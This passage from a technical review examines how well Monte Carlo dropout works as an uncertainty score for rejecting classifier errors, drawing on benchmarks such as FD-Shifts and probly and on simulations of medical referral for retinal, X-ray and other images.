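They tested the rule on ten public datasets, including medical records, credit applications and sonar signals, with rejection limits from 10% to 25%. Averaged over 32 repetitions, it almost always beat rejection by the mean or by the standard deviation alone. Accuracy on the answered cases was up to 6.65% higher. This is the most favourable result for dropout spread among these studies, since the standard deviation came second and the mean did little better than random rejection.

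That last finding is a reason to doubt that the result generalizes. A classifier should err more often when its averaged probability is close to 0.5, and confidence scores worked well on the two-class cats and dogs task. The networks' probabilities may have been unusually poor in these experiments, since their mean carried so little information.

The datasets were also small, with 208 to 2,584 rows, and the researchers divided each into four parts. If the parts were equal, the smallest dataset would have 52 test rows, so a 10% limit would allow about five rejections.

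The objective also encourages overfitting. The penalty for each rejection is $(1-\rho)/m$, where $\rho$ is the classifier's accuracy without rejection and $m$ is the number of examples. The total penalty for rejecting every example would therefore be smaller than the penalty for a single wrong answer. Within the rejection limit, the program will reject any number of correct answers to remove one more error from its training data. On a dataset of 435 rows, the rule reached 100% accuracy on the data used to fit it, but rejecting by standard deviation alone gave higher accuracy on the answered test cases. Yildirim and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

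The rule also decides whether to answer or reject for one chosen limit instead of producing a ranking. Its thresholds can reject a different share of new data than of the data used to fit them, so accuracy comparisons may involve different coverages. A fairer test would use one large labelled sample to fit a score that combines the mean and the spread, then compare full risk-coverage curves on another sample.

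### Gains that fixed predictions leave out

Holding the predictions fixed isolates the quality of the ranking, but someone who runs ten passes can also use their average as the prediction. In Schweighofer and colleagues' results, a single network with its answers ranked by its own entropy reached 87.50. Using the ensemble only to rank that network's answers raised this to 88.12. Using the ensemble for the predictions as well raised it to 90.23, so the better ranking accounts for less than a quarter of the total gain.

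With dropout, the two effects cancelled. Averaging raised accuracy from about 78.8% to 79.3%, but predictive entropy ranked the answers less well than the entropy from the ordinary pass. The averaged system with predictive entropy and the ordinary system with its own entropy both scored 86.97, so comparing only these scores would have hidden both the better predictions and the worse ranking.

Experiments with fixed predictions also can't measure the effect of training with dropout. Both scores come from a network with dropout layers, and Cattelan and Silva point out that some networks need a change of architecture to include them. If adding dropout changes the network's accuracy, it affects both scores, so the comparison doesn't show the change. Measuring this change requires a test against the best network trained without dropout layers.

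Most of these experiments also used test images much like the training images, so they do not test whether disagreement is more useful on unfamiliar inputs.

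## Benchmarks that compare whole systems

Benchmarks that measure how many errors the complete system fails to reject, which is what matters in use, give conflicting results for dropout. In one, averaged probability from convolutional networks beat softmax response on all six ordinary test sets. In a 2026 comparison of 23 methods, dropout did slightly worse than a single ordinary network, while an ensemble of separate networks did better than both. Results vary even more under distribution shift, though none of the benchmarks shows a consistent advantage for mutual information there.

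### Why accuracy and ranking belong in one measure

Jaeger and colleagues argue that dropout changes which inputs a system gets wrong, so systems with and without it are effectively tested on different sets of errors. In an example with ten inputs, system A makes one error, which it ranks fifth in confidence. Only four of its nine correct answers rank above the error, so its failure AUROC is 0.44. System B ranks the inputs in the same order and makes the same error, but also gets the two lowest-ranked inputs wrong. Its failure AUROC is 0.86, higher than A's despite the two extra errors. AURC, for which lower is better, is 0.085 for A and 0.116 for B, so it correctly ranks A as the better system.

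Excess AURC reintroduces the problem, because it subtracts the AURC that a perfect ordering of the same answers would give. In this example it is 0.075 for A and 0.051 for B, so it ranks B, the worse system, above A. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend plain AURC as the main measure.

This is a good argument about which system to deploy, but readers cannot tell from a single AURC whether a gain came from accuracy or from ranking. Jaeger and colleagues also publish accuracy and failure AUROC, so readers of their results can tell.

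### The FD-Shifts benchmark

The FD-Shifts benchmark uses six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras), CAMELYON (lymph node tissue that may contain tumours) and BREEDS (ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad categories).

The benchmark covers several kinds of distribution shift. For corruption shift, Jaeger and colleagues applied 15 types of image damage to the CIFAR test sets at five intensities. In sub-class shift, the images belong to a known class but come from a part of it that the network has never seen, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog. The researchers also count new cameras and new hospitals as sub-class shift. In new-class shift, the images belong to none of the known classes, so every answer is wrong.

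The researchers tested convolutional networks (a small one on SVHN, VGG-13 on the CIFAR sets and ResNet-50 on the rest) and a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. MC dropout used 50 passes, and most figures are averages over five training runs. The architecture stayed the same across scores, but the training settings varied. For scores that need only one pass, they used validation data to decide whether to train with dropout. For the transformer, they chose a separate learning rate for each method.

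### Results on ordinary test data

The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the convolutional networks on ordinary test images; lower is better.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | BREEDS | CAMELYON | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 62.3 |
| Averaged probability | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 52.6 |
| Predictive entropy | 72.4 | 5.43 | 4.82 | 7.89 | 6.93 | 53.5 |
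| Expected entropy | 72.5 | 5.49 | 4.85 | 7.94 | 6.94 | 54.1 |
| Mutual information | 76.9 | 5.71 | 4.91 | 8.19 | 7.40 | 53.5 |

In every column, averaged probability is better than softmax response and at least as good as the other three dropout scores. Its advantage over softmax response is 2% on SVHN and 31% on CAMELYON. The four dropout scores rank the same averaged predictions, so their results differ only because of the ranking.

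The study is better known for its claim that no method from the literature beats a simple softmax baseline. Jaeger and colleagues count averaged probability as one of the softmax baselines, so this is not a verdict against dropout. They claim that either softmax response or averaged probability comes first or close to first on ordinary data and on every shift except new classes. More elaborate methods fell short, such as ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers, which trains the network with an extra output for abstaining.

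Even stated this way, the headline finding overstates how well the baselines performed. On CAMELYON, the abstention output of Deep Gamblers had an AURC of 4.08, well below the 6.93 for averaged probability. On three of the six datasets, the best system combined Deep Gamblers training with averaged dropout probabilities.

On CIFAR-100, very little of dropout's gain comes from better ranking. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 75.5%, while failure AUROC barely changed, from 0.874 to 0.875. An accuracy gain of that size lowers AURC by about 1 point if the ordering is perfect and by 4 points if it is random, so it could explain most of the actual drop of 3.2 points. On iWildCam, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.4% and failure AUROC from 0.891 to 0.902. On BREEDS, the dropout system was slightly less accurate but ranked its answers better.

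The CIFAR-100 results also show that training with dropout can make a network worse. The network selected on validation data for softmax response was trained without dropout and classified 75.1% of the images correctly. A network trained with dropout classified only 73.3% correctly on its ordinary pass, and averaging 50 passes raised this to 75.5%. In a separate test, softmax response from a network with the same 73.3% accuracy had an AURC of 77.4. If this was the dropout network, as seems likely, the 50 passes cut its AURC by 13%, to 67.0, but about two thirds of that improvement only made up for the harm done by training with dropout. Compared with the network trained without dropout, the reduction was 5%.

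This explanation doesn't cover CIFAR-10, SVHN and CAMELYON, where the softmax response models were also trained with dropout, a choice made on validation data. The gains on those datasets are more likely to come from the Monte Carlo passes.

With the Vision Transformer, averaged probability beat softmax response on five of the six ordinary test sets, though by small absolute margins, such as 13.7 against 14.2 on CIFAR-100. On iWildCam, averaged probability was clearly worse, at 113 against 86.1.

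### Results under distribution shift

When the correct answer is still one of the known classes, the results depend heavily on the network. The table again shows AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Test images | Convolutional, softmax response | Convolutional, averaged probability | Transformer, softmax response | Transformer, averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 69.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 145 |
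| BREEDS, new sub-classes | 175 | 173 | 105 | 108 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 62.5 | 304 |
| CIFAR-100, new sub-classes | 230 | 217 | 70.0 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 9.77 | 18.2 |

For the convolutional networks, dropout helped on every shift in the table except the new hospital. It also helped on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where AURC fell from 289 to 269.

The gain on corrupted CIFAR-10 images came almost entirely from accuracy, which rose from 72.8% to 75.0%. Averaging hardly changed how well the scores ranked correct predictions above errors, with failure AUROC going from 0.865 to 0.866. Calibration improved much more, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.16 to 0.07. Calibration alone would therefore greatly overstate how much averaging improved error detection.

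For the transformer, dropout was worse on every shift, and much worse on CAMELYON. Both transformers were 99.6% accurate on ordinary tissue images. On images from the new hospital, accuracy was 83.4% without dropout and 60.5% with it, in a task with only two classes. Failure AUROC was also lower with dropout, at 0.644 compared with 0.786. The loss of accuracy matters more than the poorer ranking, because even a perfect ordering of answers that are 60.5% accurate would give an AURC of about 91, which is worse than the 62.5 that the transformer without dropout achieved.

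Jaeger and colleagues do not explain this failure, but their training settings may have caused it. They trained the two transformers separately, with a learning rate of 0.001 for the one without dropout and 0.003 for the one with it. They chose these rates by training once with each candidate rate and comparing AURC on ordinary validation images. When networks are almost perfect on such images, this comparison can give little indication of which one will work well on images from a new hospital. The higher learning rate may have moved the transformer with dropout further from its pretrained weights and made it less robust.

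The other results fit this explanation only partly. On iWildCam and CIFAR-10, where AURC roughly doubled, the dropout transformer also had the higher learning rate. For the new CIFAR-100 sub-classes, both systems were trained with dropout at the same learning rate, and the gap was much smaller. But on BREEDS the dropout transformer had ten times the learning rate and did almost as well as the other system. The transformer results are therefore evidence of the risk of choosing a system on familiar data, but weaker evidence about the effect of the dropout passes. A direct test would compare the ordinary and averaged outputs of one transformer on the shifted images.

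### Mutual information on unfamiliar images

Jaeger and colleagues looked for an advantage of mutual information under distribution shift and did not find one. Mutual information should do best there if it measures what the network has yet to learn. With the convolutional networks, it had a higher (worse) AURC than both averaged probability and expected entropy on all six shifts that preserve the known classes. On the new hospital's images it scored 164, against 151 for each of the other two. By the usual interpretation, expected entropy should have done worse than mutual information on those images.

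New classes are the more favourable case for mutual information. For these tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the network's ordinary mistakes and counted every foreign image as an error. Mutual information had the lowest AURC of the four dropout scores in two tests of the CIFAR-100 network, but only by small margins, such as 302 to predictive entropy's 306 on Tiny ImageNet images. It did badly elsewhere. When iWildCam contained unknown animals, its failure AUROC was 0.769, compared with 0.868 for predictive entropy from the same passes. When a CIFAR-10 network was tested on images of house numbers, the AURC was 453 with mutual information and 429 with expected entropy.

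AURC needs care in these tests because it depends on the number of foreign images. On SVHN with some digits held out of training, dropout's averaged probability had a worse AURC than softmax response (164 against 132) but a better failure AUROC (0.946 against 0.939). The dropout system answered 53.0% of its test images correctly, and the softmax response system answered 58.7% of its own correctly. Each run held out a random 40% of the digits, so the dropout runs probably had more foreign images. Comparisons between dropout scores avoid this problem because those scores share the same predictions and test images.

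Other measures of disagreement between passes can do better than mutual information. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six measures of disagreement on the same sets of predictions. Three treat the passes as samples from a distribution: mutual information, the variance summed over classes, and Wasserstein distance, which here means how far the passes lie from a central prediction. The other three take the lowest and highest probability for each class across the passes, then measure the size of the set of distributions that fit within those limits.

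Wang and colleagues obtained predictions in six ways, including MC dropout with ten passes, and ran each setup ten times. Their four main rejection tests used CIFAR-10, photographs of ships, and tissue images from the CAMELYON collection with and without a change of scanner. Mutual information was significantly worse than both variance and Wasserstein distance in 23 of the 24 combinations of test and prediction method. With MC dropout on the tissue images with the scanner change, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 0.951 for mutual information, 0.957 for variance and 0.959 for Wasserstein distance (higher is better). The best set-based measures did about as well as Wasserstein distance, so choosing between sets and distributions mattered less than choosing the formula.

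Mutual information may perform worse than Wasserstein distance because it gives extra weight to disagreement about improbable classes. In the earlier four-input example, the passes give 0.62 and 0.38 on input C, each 0.12 from their mean, and 0.90 and 0.70 on input D, each 0.10 from their mean. Wasserstein distance therefore rejects C first, while mutual information rejects D first, although D has the lower expected error.

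Wang and colleagues tested neither softmax response nor averaged probability, so these results don't show that any measure of disagreement is worth using. The results on the tissue images were also unstable. On the ordinary tissue images, dropout's score had a standard deviation of about 0.12 between runs, far larger than any difference between measures.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none that provides one score responding only to aleatoric uncertainty and another responding only to epistemic uncertainty. This is consistent with the finding that mutual information does not stand out under shift. If the two scores respond to much the same things, subtracting one from the total uncertainty may mostly discard information about errors.

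### Rounding errors in the softmax baseline

Dropout's apparent advantage in some comparisons may come partly from rounding, which makes the highest softmax probabilities tie at exactly 1. With two classes, the larger probability rounds to 1 once its raw output exceeds the other by about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic, 17 in 32-bit and 37 in 64-bit.

Jaeger and colleagues noticed the effect when they stored raw outputs in 16 bits to save space and the softmax results became much worse. Returning to the usual 32 bits did not fully fix this for the Vision Transformer. On CIFAR-10, rounding still affected 82% of the images and raised the AURC of softmax response (multiplied by 1,000) from 0.95 at 64 bits to 3.48. On BREEDS, it affected 53% of the images and raised AURC from 1.89 to 4.56. The convolutional networks were less confident, so the effect on them was slight, with an AURC of 77.43 against 77.39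 on CIFAR-100.

Dropout's averaged probability scored 0.86 with the transformer on CIFAR-10. That would look like a fourfold improvement over the 32-bit baseline, but the real difference is between 0.95 and 0.86. Rounding can affect the average too, but a single less confident pass may be enough to break a tie. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the raw outputs to 64 bits before the softmax, or dividing them by a constant so that fewer probabilities round to 1.

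### A comparison with ensembles and other Bayesian methods

FD-Shifts did not include ensembles or other approximations of the posterior. Hofman and colleagues compared these with dropout and a single network in *probly*. The table shows the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, averaged over three runs. Higher values are better, and subtracting a value from 1 gives the average selective risk.

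| System | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| MC dropout | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.993 |
| Variational network | 0.930 | 0.982 |
| Ensemble of separate networks | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| Ensemble of last layers | 0.902 | 0.994 |
| Variational last layer | 0.917 | 0.994 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 0.914 | 0.994 |

On ImageNet, the average selective risk was 7.3% for the single network, 7.9% for dropout and 6.5% for the ensemble. These differences are larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.001 or less for all three systems. On CIFAR-10, dropout had an average risk of 1.0%, more than three times the ensemble's.

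Hofman and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 and 100 forward passes, while their ensemble had only ten networks. On ImageNet, they started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. ResNet-50 normally has no dropout, so the network had only those 20 epochs to adapt to losing half its units, which may have put dropout at a disadvantage. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage, because all ten networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in the further training.

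The variational network is the least consistent method in the table. It beat the single network on ImageNet, where its prior was centred on the pretrained weights, but was the worst of these systems on CIFAR-10, where it was trained from scratch with a prior centred on zero. Its better result on ImageNet may therefore be due as much to good starting weights as to Bayesian inference.

Hofman and colleagues ranked dropout's answers by predictive entropy. A different measure of total uncertainty would not have fixed its poor result on ImageNet, since none of the three they tried lowered its average risk below 7.9%. However, temperature scaling, which divides all the raw outputs by one constant and never changes the predicted class, lowered the result on ImageNet from 0.927 to 0.914. That drop is about twice as large as the gap between dropout and the single network. With 1,000 classes, making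 all the probabilities sharper or flatter can change the order of the inputs. Averaging dropout passes also changes how sharp the probabilities are, so some of dropout's deficit may come from this rather than from poor passes.

The study also tested how well each system's epistemic score detects foreign images. On ImageNet, dropout's AUROC was 0.773 for images similar to the training classes and 0.780 for very different ones, almost the same as the single network's 0.777 and 0.779. On CIFAR-10, dropout was clearly worse than the single network, with 0.838 against 0.872 for similar images. On ImageNet, the Laplace approximation reached 0.821 for very different images, one of the better results, although it had been worse than dropout at rejecting errors.

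### Why the benchmarks disagree

On CIFAR-10, dropout lowered AURC from 5.62 to 5.23 in FD-Shifts but raised it from about 7 to about 10, in the same units, in *probly*. The baselines probably explain some of this difference. In FD-Shifts, softmax response also came from a network trained with dropout, so any harm from that training affected both systems, whereas in *probly* it affected only the dropout system. The architectures also differ, since FD-Shifts used a VGG network, a type that usually includes dropout, while Hofman and colleagues added dropout at a high rate to a ResNet-18 for *probly*.

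A network trained with dropout will therefore often benefit from averaging its passes, but someone choosing a system from scratch may do better without dropout. The CIFAR-100 results in FD-Shifts also suggest this, although the averaged passes still did slightly better there than the best network without dropout.

The evidence on last-layer methods conflicts more directly. In *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) separated learning image features from estimating uncertainty. They compared several ways of getting multiple predictions from the last layer with little computation, including dropout passes and ensembles of weights saved during training. These methods strongly outperformed a single set of weights on ImageNet, and modeling uncertainty in more layers added little.

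In *probly*, both last-layer methods did worse than the single network on ImageNet. Much of that result comes from the choice of score. Ranking by averaged probability instead of predictive entropy lowers the last-layer ensemble's average selective risk from 9.8% to 7.5%, just above the single network's 7.3%.

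## Referral simulations and error detection on medical images

MC dropout had an early success as a rejection score in 2017, on photographs of the retina. In later results, its advantage over softmax response ranges from large to none, and in some of them part of the advantage comes from training with dropout rather than from the repeated passes. All of this evidence comes from stored images, and no published study appears to have tested dropout scores on patients as they arrived at a clinic.

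### How a simulated referral works

In a referral simulation, a researcher runs a trained classifier on stored images with known diagnoses, ranks the images by uncertainty, and sets aside the most uncertain ones as if referring them to a doctor. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on the remaining images. The referral rate is one minus the coverage, and the error rate on the remaining images is the selective risk.

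Many of these studies also report a diagnostic AUC, the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher disease probability than a random healthy one. It differs from failure AUROC, which compares right answers with wrong ones, and it can fall even when referral removes mostly errors. Take 100 invented images:

| Disease probability | Healthy images | Diseased images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70 | 5 |
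| 0.40 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 5 |

With a decision threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses 15 diseased images. Referring the 20 images in the middle row lowers the error rate from 15% to about 6%. But the diagnostic AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.75, because the five confidently missed images make up a quarter of the diseased images before referral and half of those that remain afterward. A drop in diagnostic AUC is therefore weak evidence that a rejection score fails to find errors.

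### The first retinal study

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 35,126 photographs from a Kaggle competition to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. They applied dropout at a rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer and ran 100 passes per image. They used the mean disease probability across passes as the prediction and its standard deviation as the uncertainty. With two classes, this standard deviation ranks images in the same order as predicted-class variance.

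When the task was to detect any degree of disease, referring the most uncertain 20% of images left an accuracy of at least 90% on the rest, compared with about 87% when the referred images were chosen at random. Diagnostic AUC rose steadily with the referral rate, including on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs that played no part in training:

| Test images and task | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
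|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, any disease | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle, more advanced disease | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, any disease | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, more advanced disease | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

For comparison, Leibig and colleagues turned dropout off and ranked the images by the entropy of the ordinary output. Diagnostic AUC improved less than with dropout. In the test for any disease, AUC was lower than with random referral until the referral rate reached about 30%. They concluded that their results required Bayesian methods.

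That conclusion is too strong. The "worse than random" result concerns diagnostic AUC, which can fall while the error rate improves. The ordinary output also worked as an uncertainty score for another network in the study, a competition entry with dropout only in its fully connected layers. The entropy of the averaged passes did about as well as the standard deviation across passes, so the experiment supports averaging the passes more than measuring their disagreement.

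### Larger comparisons on the same disease

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest evidence that the dropout passes themselves help. Filos and colleagues used the same networks for softmax response and MC dropout, with a dropout rate of 0.2 and 100 passes, and ranked the dropout answers by predictive entropy. They tested on the American Kaggle photographs and on photographs from India, taken with different equipment. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over nine training runs.

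| System | American, no referral | American, half referred | Indian, no referral | Indian, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pass | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| MC dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Mean-field variational network | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |

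On the American photographs, averaging barely changed accuracy before referral, so almost all of dropout's advantage came from better ranking. Filos and colleagues attribute this advantage to epistemic uncertainty, which the ordinary output does not capture.

The ordinary pass did suspiciously badly. Referring half the images by its output caught only about 56% of the errors, while referring half at random would catch 50% on average. In later work on the same collection, a plain network caught about 82%. The dropout passes may have helped so much because these networks' ordinary outputs were poor at ranking images by their chance of error.

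In the later *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) used ResNet-50, a much larger network, tried at least 32 settings for each method and ran five passes per image. They tested two kinds of shift, a change of country and a change of severity. For the change of country, they again trained on American photographs and tested on Indian ones. For the change of severity, they trained without the severe cases and tested only on those. The table shows accuracy in percent for single networks of each kind and for an ensemble of three plain networks.

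| System | American, none / half referred | Indian, none / half referred | Severe cases, none / half referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88.6 / 95.9 | 86.2 / 87.6 | 74.4 / 93.2 |
| MC dropout | 90.9 / 97.4 | 86.8 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 99.5 |
| Mean-field variational network | 85.7 / 94.5 | 84.1 / 92.1 | 71.5 / 86.7 |
| Ensemble of plain networks | 90.3 / 97.2 | 87.5 / 92.4 | 74.5 / 89.8 |

On the American photographs, dropout was the best of the single networks. It was also the only method, alone or in an ensemble, to meet the British screening standard of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity (the shares of diseased and healthy people whom the test classifies correctly). Referring half the images caught about 86% of dropout's errors and 82% of the plain network's. If dropout had also caught only 82%, its error rate on the remaining half would have been about 3.3%, compared with the 2.6%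 it achieved and the plain network's 4.1%. So roughly half of the improvement came from dropout making fewer errors before any images were referred.

Dropout did best by far on severe disease. It made about half as many errors as the plain network before any referral, and referral removed nearly all of them. The mean-field network did worse than the plain one there.

On the Indian photographs, the ranking of the methods almost reversed. Referring half of them caught about 55% of the dropout network's errors and about 55% of the plain network's, hardly better than chance. It caught about 75% of the mean-field network's errors, although that network had the lowest accuracy of the four before referral. Dropout's predictive entropy was usually lower on Indian photographs than on American ones, even though the network made more errors on them, so its AUROC for detecting Indian photographs was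 0.376, worse than chance.

Band and colleagues describe referral as harmful on the Indian photographs for most methods, because diagnostic AUC fell. For dropout, AUC dropped from 94.0% without referral to 65.3% with 70% of the photographs referred, but accuracy rose slightly, from 86.8% to 88.2%. Dropout referral was therefore nearly useless for avoiding errors in this test, but it did not increase the error rate.

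### The confound from training with dropout

Dropout reduces overfitting, so a network trained with it may make fewer errors, or rank them better, even with a single pass. If the softmax baseline comes from a network trained without dropout, the comparison mixes the effect of this regularisation with the effect of running multiple passes.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker make this criticism of Band and colleagues' study and of the paper that introduced SWAG in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022). The criticism seems to matter for the retinal results. Band and colleagues' dropout system was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than their plain network on American photographs, but averaging the passes of a fixed network added only 0.3 points in Filos and colleagues' study. Most of the 2.3 points therefore probably came from training. The criticism does not apply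 to Filos and colleagues' study or to Leibig and colleagues' main comparison, which used the same trained networks with dropout on and off.

Bernhardt and colleagues trained every model with dropout and left it on at prediction time only for MC dropout. They compared nine confidence scores on six datasets: tissue slides, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and the American retinal photographs. They chose a dropout rate of 0.1 on validation data and ran ten passes because they saw no notable improvement with more. Their main measure was failure AUROC. They avoided risk-coverage curves, which Jaeger and colleagues chose, because these curves also reward accuracy.

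No method, including dropout, a last-layer Laplace approximation, SWAG and ensembles of three networks, consistently beat softmax response. The ensembles were more accurate than single networks but not consistently better at ranking their answers. Two further architectures gave the same overall result for the methods that did not need separate training. Even with a threshold that rejected 20% of correct answers, softmax response accepted a large share of the errors on most datasets.

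Dropout may have failed to help partly because averaging the passes changed the predictions very little. Accuracy on the CT scans and ultrasound images was the same to three decimals with and without averaging, as was diagnostic AUC on the retinal photographs (0.899). A dropout rate of 0.1 produces little spread between passes, so the averaged probabilities may have ranked the images in almost the same order as the ordinary ones. The study is good evidence against this common configuration but weaker evidence against higher rates.

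The experiments also show a problem with using entropy in medicine. For X-ray and retinal images, Bernhardt and colleagues set the decision threshold so that the classifier would flag 20% of healthy validation images, and therefore left dropout's entropy score out of those tests. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and an image has a disease probability of 0.25. The classifier labels the image diseased, even though its own probabilities give that label a 75% chance of being wrong. Yet entropy ranks this prediction as safer than one for an image with a disease probability of 0.5, where the chance of error is only 50%. Using the averaged probability of the predicted class as the score avoids this mistake.

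Averaging over dropout samples sometimes changes the predictions. *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports that adding dropout sampling raised diagnostic performance by 1.39% to 2.24% in three networks. In the best of them, performance rose by 6.1% on basal cell carcinoma but did not rise significantly on melanoma, so an improvement in overall accuracy may not extend to the disease that matters most.

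### Silent failures under distribution shift

A silent failure is a wrong answer with a high confidence score, which a referral system would let through. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, applied the approach of the FD-Shifts benchmark to four kinds of biomedical image. They corrupted images with blur, noise and brightness changes, and held out some hospitals, laboratory batches and types of lesion from training. They trained all their models with dropout. The table shows AURC multiplied by 100, averaged over three runs; lower is better. The last three columns are dropout scores.

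| Test images | Softmax response | Averaged probability | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ordinary | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Chest X-rays, corrupted | 18.6 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Chest X-rays, new source | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Cell microscopy, ordinary | 13.3 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| Cell microscopy, corrupted | 55.6 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
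| Cell microscopy, new batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Lung nodules, ordinary | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 5.68 |
| Lung nodules, corrupted | 8.18 | 7.13 | 7.13 | 7.16 |
| Lung nodules, new appearance | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.9 |

Averaged probability beat softmax response in eight of these nine tests. The gain was 13% on ordinary and corrupted lung scans but only 2% to 5% on most of the other tests. Some of the gain may come from better predictions.

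Bungert and colleagues call averaged dropout probability the best method overall. Yet they also say that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline, apparently because they count averaged dropout probability as a softmax baseline, as FD-Shifts does.

Their fourth dataset, photographs of skin lesions, provides no evidence about dropout. In each of the four tests, softmax response and all three dropout scores have the same AURC, which ranges from 0.544 on ordinary images to 49.3 on new types of lesion. The scores would match like this if dropout had been inactive at prediction time, since every pass would then equal the ordinary one. A value of 49.3 is alarming in any case, because it means an average selective risk of about one half in a two-class task.

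The averages also hid the fact that similar shifts could have opposite effects. On chest X-rays, dropout made the results worse at every level of darkening but improved them when the images were brightened. A hospital that found dropout helpful on overexposed images therefore could not infer that it would help on underexposed ones. Bungert and colleagues judge that none of the systems is reliable enough for high-stakes clinical use.

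### Recent studies and the missing clinical evidence

Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, simulated referral with a network that classified brain scans into three types of tumour or none, using 20 passes and dropout only in the last layers. Referring the 5% of scans with the highest predictive entropy raised accuracy from about 96% to 98%. In the test set of 1,112 scans, about 56 would be referred, including about 21 that the network had misclassified, and roughly as many misclassified scans would not be referred.

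Sharma did not rank the same scans by softmax response, so the study cannot show that the dropout passes were necessary. Luck can also strongly affect such a test. Two training runs of the same network both reached 96.49% accuracy, but their AURCs were 0.0027 and 0.0204. About three errors at the very top of the ranking would be enough to produce that difference.

Almost half of the dataset's images belonged to groups of near-duplicates. An early version of the project reached 98.9% accuracy with a random split that put copies in both the training and test sets. Sharma then kept each group within one set, but the files do not identify patients, so different scans of one person may still be in both. Accuracy and referral quality could therefore be lower for new patients.

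*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for retinal screening, uses 50 dropout passes to reduce sampling noise. It ranks dropout's answers by the standard deviation over passes and the ordinary network's answers by their top probability. The two methods therefore differ in both the scoring formula and the source of the probabilities, so any difference in their results could come from either.

The scoping review *Artificial intelligence uncertainty quantification in radiotherapy applications* found that MC dropout was the most common way of estimating uncertainty in its field, probably because it requires few changes to existing networks. Its popularity is not much of a guide to its quality, and according to the review, it is unclear whether any method is generally superior.

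As of late 2026, no published prospective study appears to have used dropout scores to decide which patients a doctor would see, and no routine use of them for that purpose appears to be documented. Bernhardt and colleagues cite medical triage systems with automatic reject options for electrocardiograms and breast screening, but the breast screening study was retrospective. Evidence that a reject option works in those settings would not show that dropout is a good way to build one.

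### Doctors, workload and unfamiliar cases

Selective risk leaves out the doctors' own mistakes. If $R$ is the selective risk, $\phi$ the coverage and $d$ the doctors' error rate on the referred cases, the error rate of the whole system is

$$\phi R+(1-\phi)d.$$

In Band and colleagues' test on American photographs, the dropout network had an error rate of 9.1% without referral. With half the images referred, its error rate on the rest was 2.6%, which implies 15.6% on the referred half. Referral therefore reduces the total error rate only if doctors err on fewer than 15.6% of the referred images.

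Doctors may also find the referred images harder than average. When Leibig and colleagues referred images whose standard deviation over dropout passes exceeded 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients whose two eyes had different diagnoses, compared with about 8% of the images the system kept. Showing the doctor the classifier's rejected answer may do further harm, since Bernhardt and colleagues cite evidence that wrong predictions can mislead even experts.

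Referral can create a large workload. Referring half of Band and colleagues' 42,670 American test images would give doctors 21,335 images to read and catch about 3,300 errors, or about one for every six images read. Band and colleagues suggest choosing the lowest referral rate that reaches a target accuracy, or setting the rate by how many cases the doctors can handle. These rates are shares of images, and the share of patients affected can be higher. If each patient has two photographs, referring 20% of the photographs affects between 20% and 40% of the patients.

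Referral sometimes achieves very little. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) reports a simulation on brain scans in which sending 25% of the outputs to experts raised the average overlap between predicted and true tumour outlines in the remaining outputs from 0.990 to 0.994.

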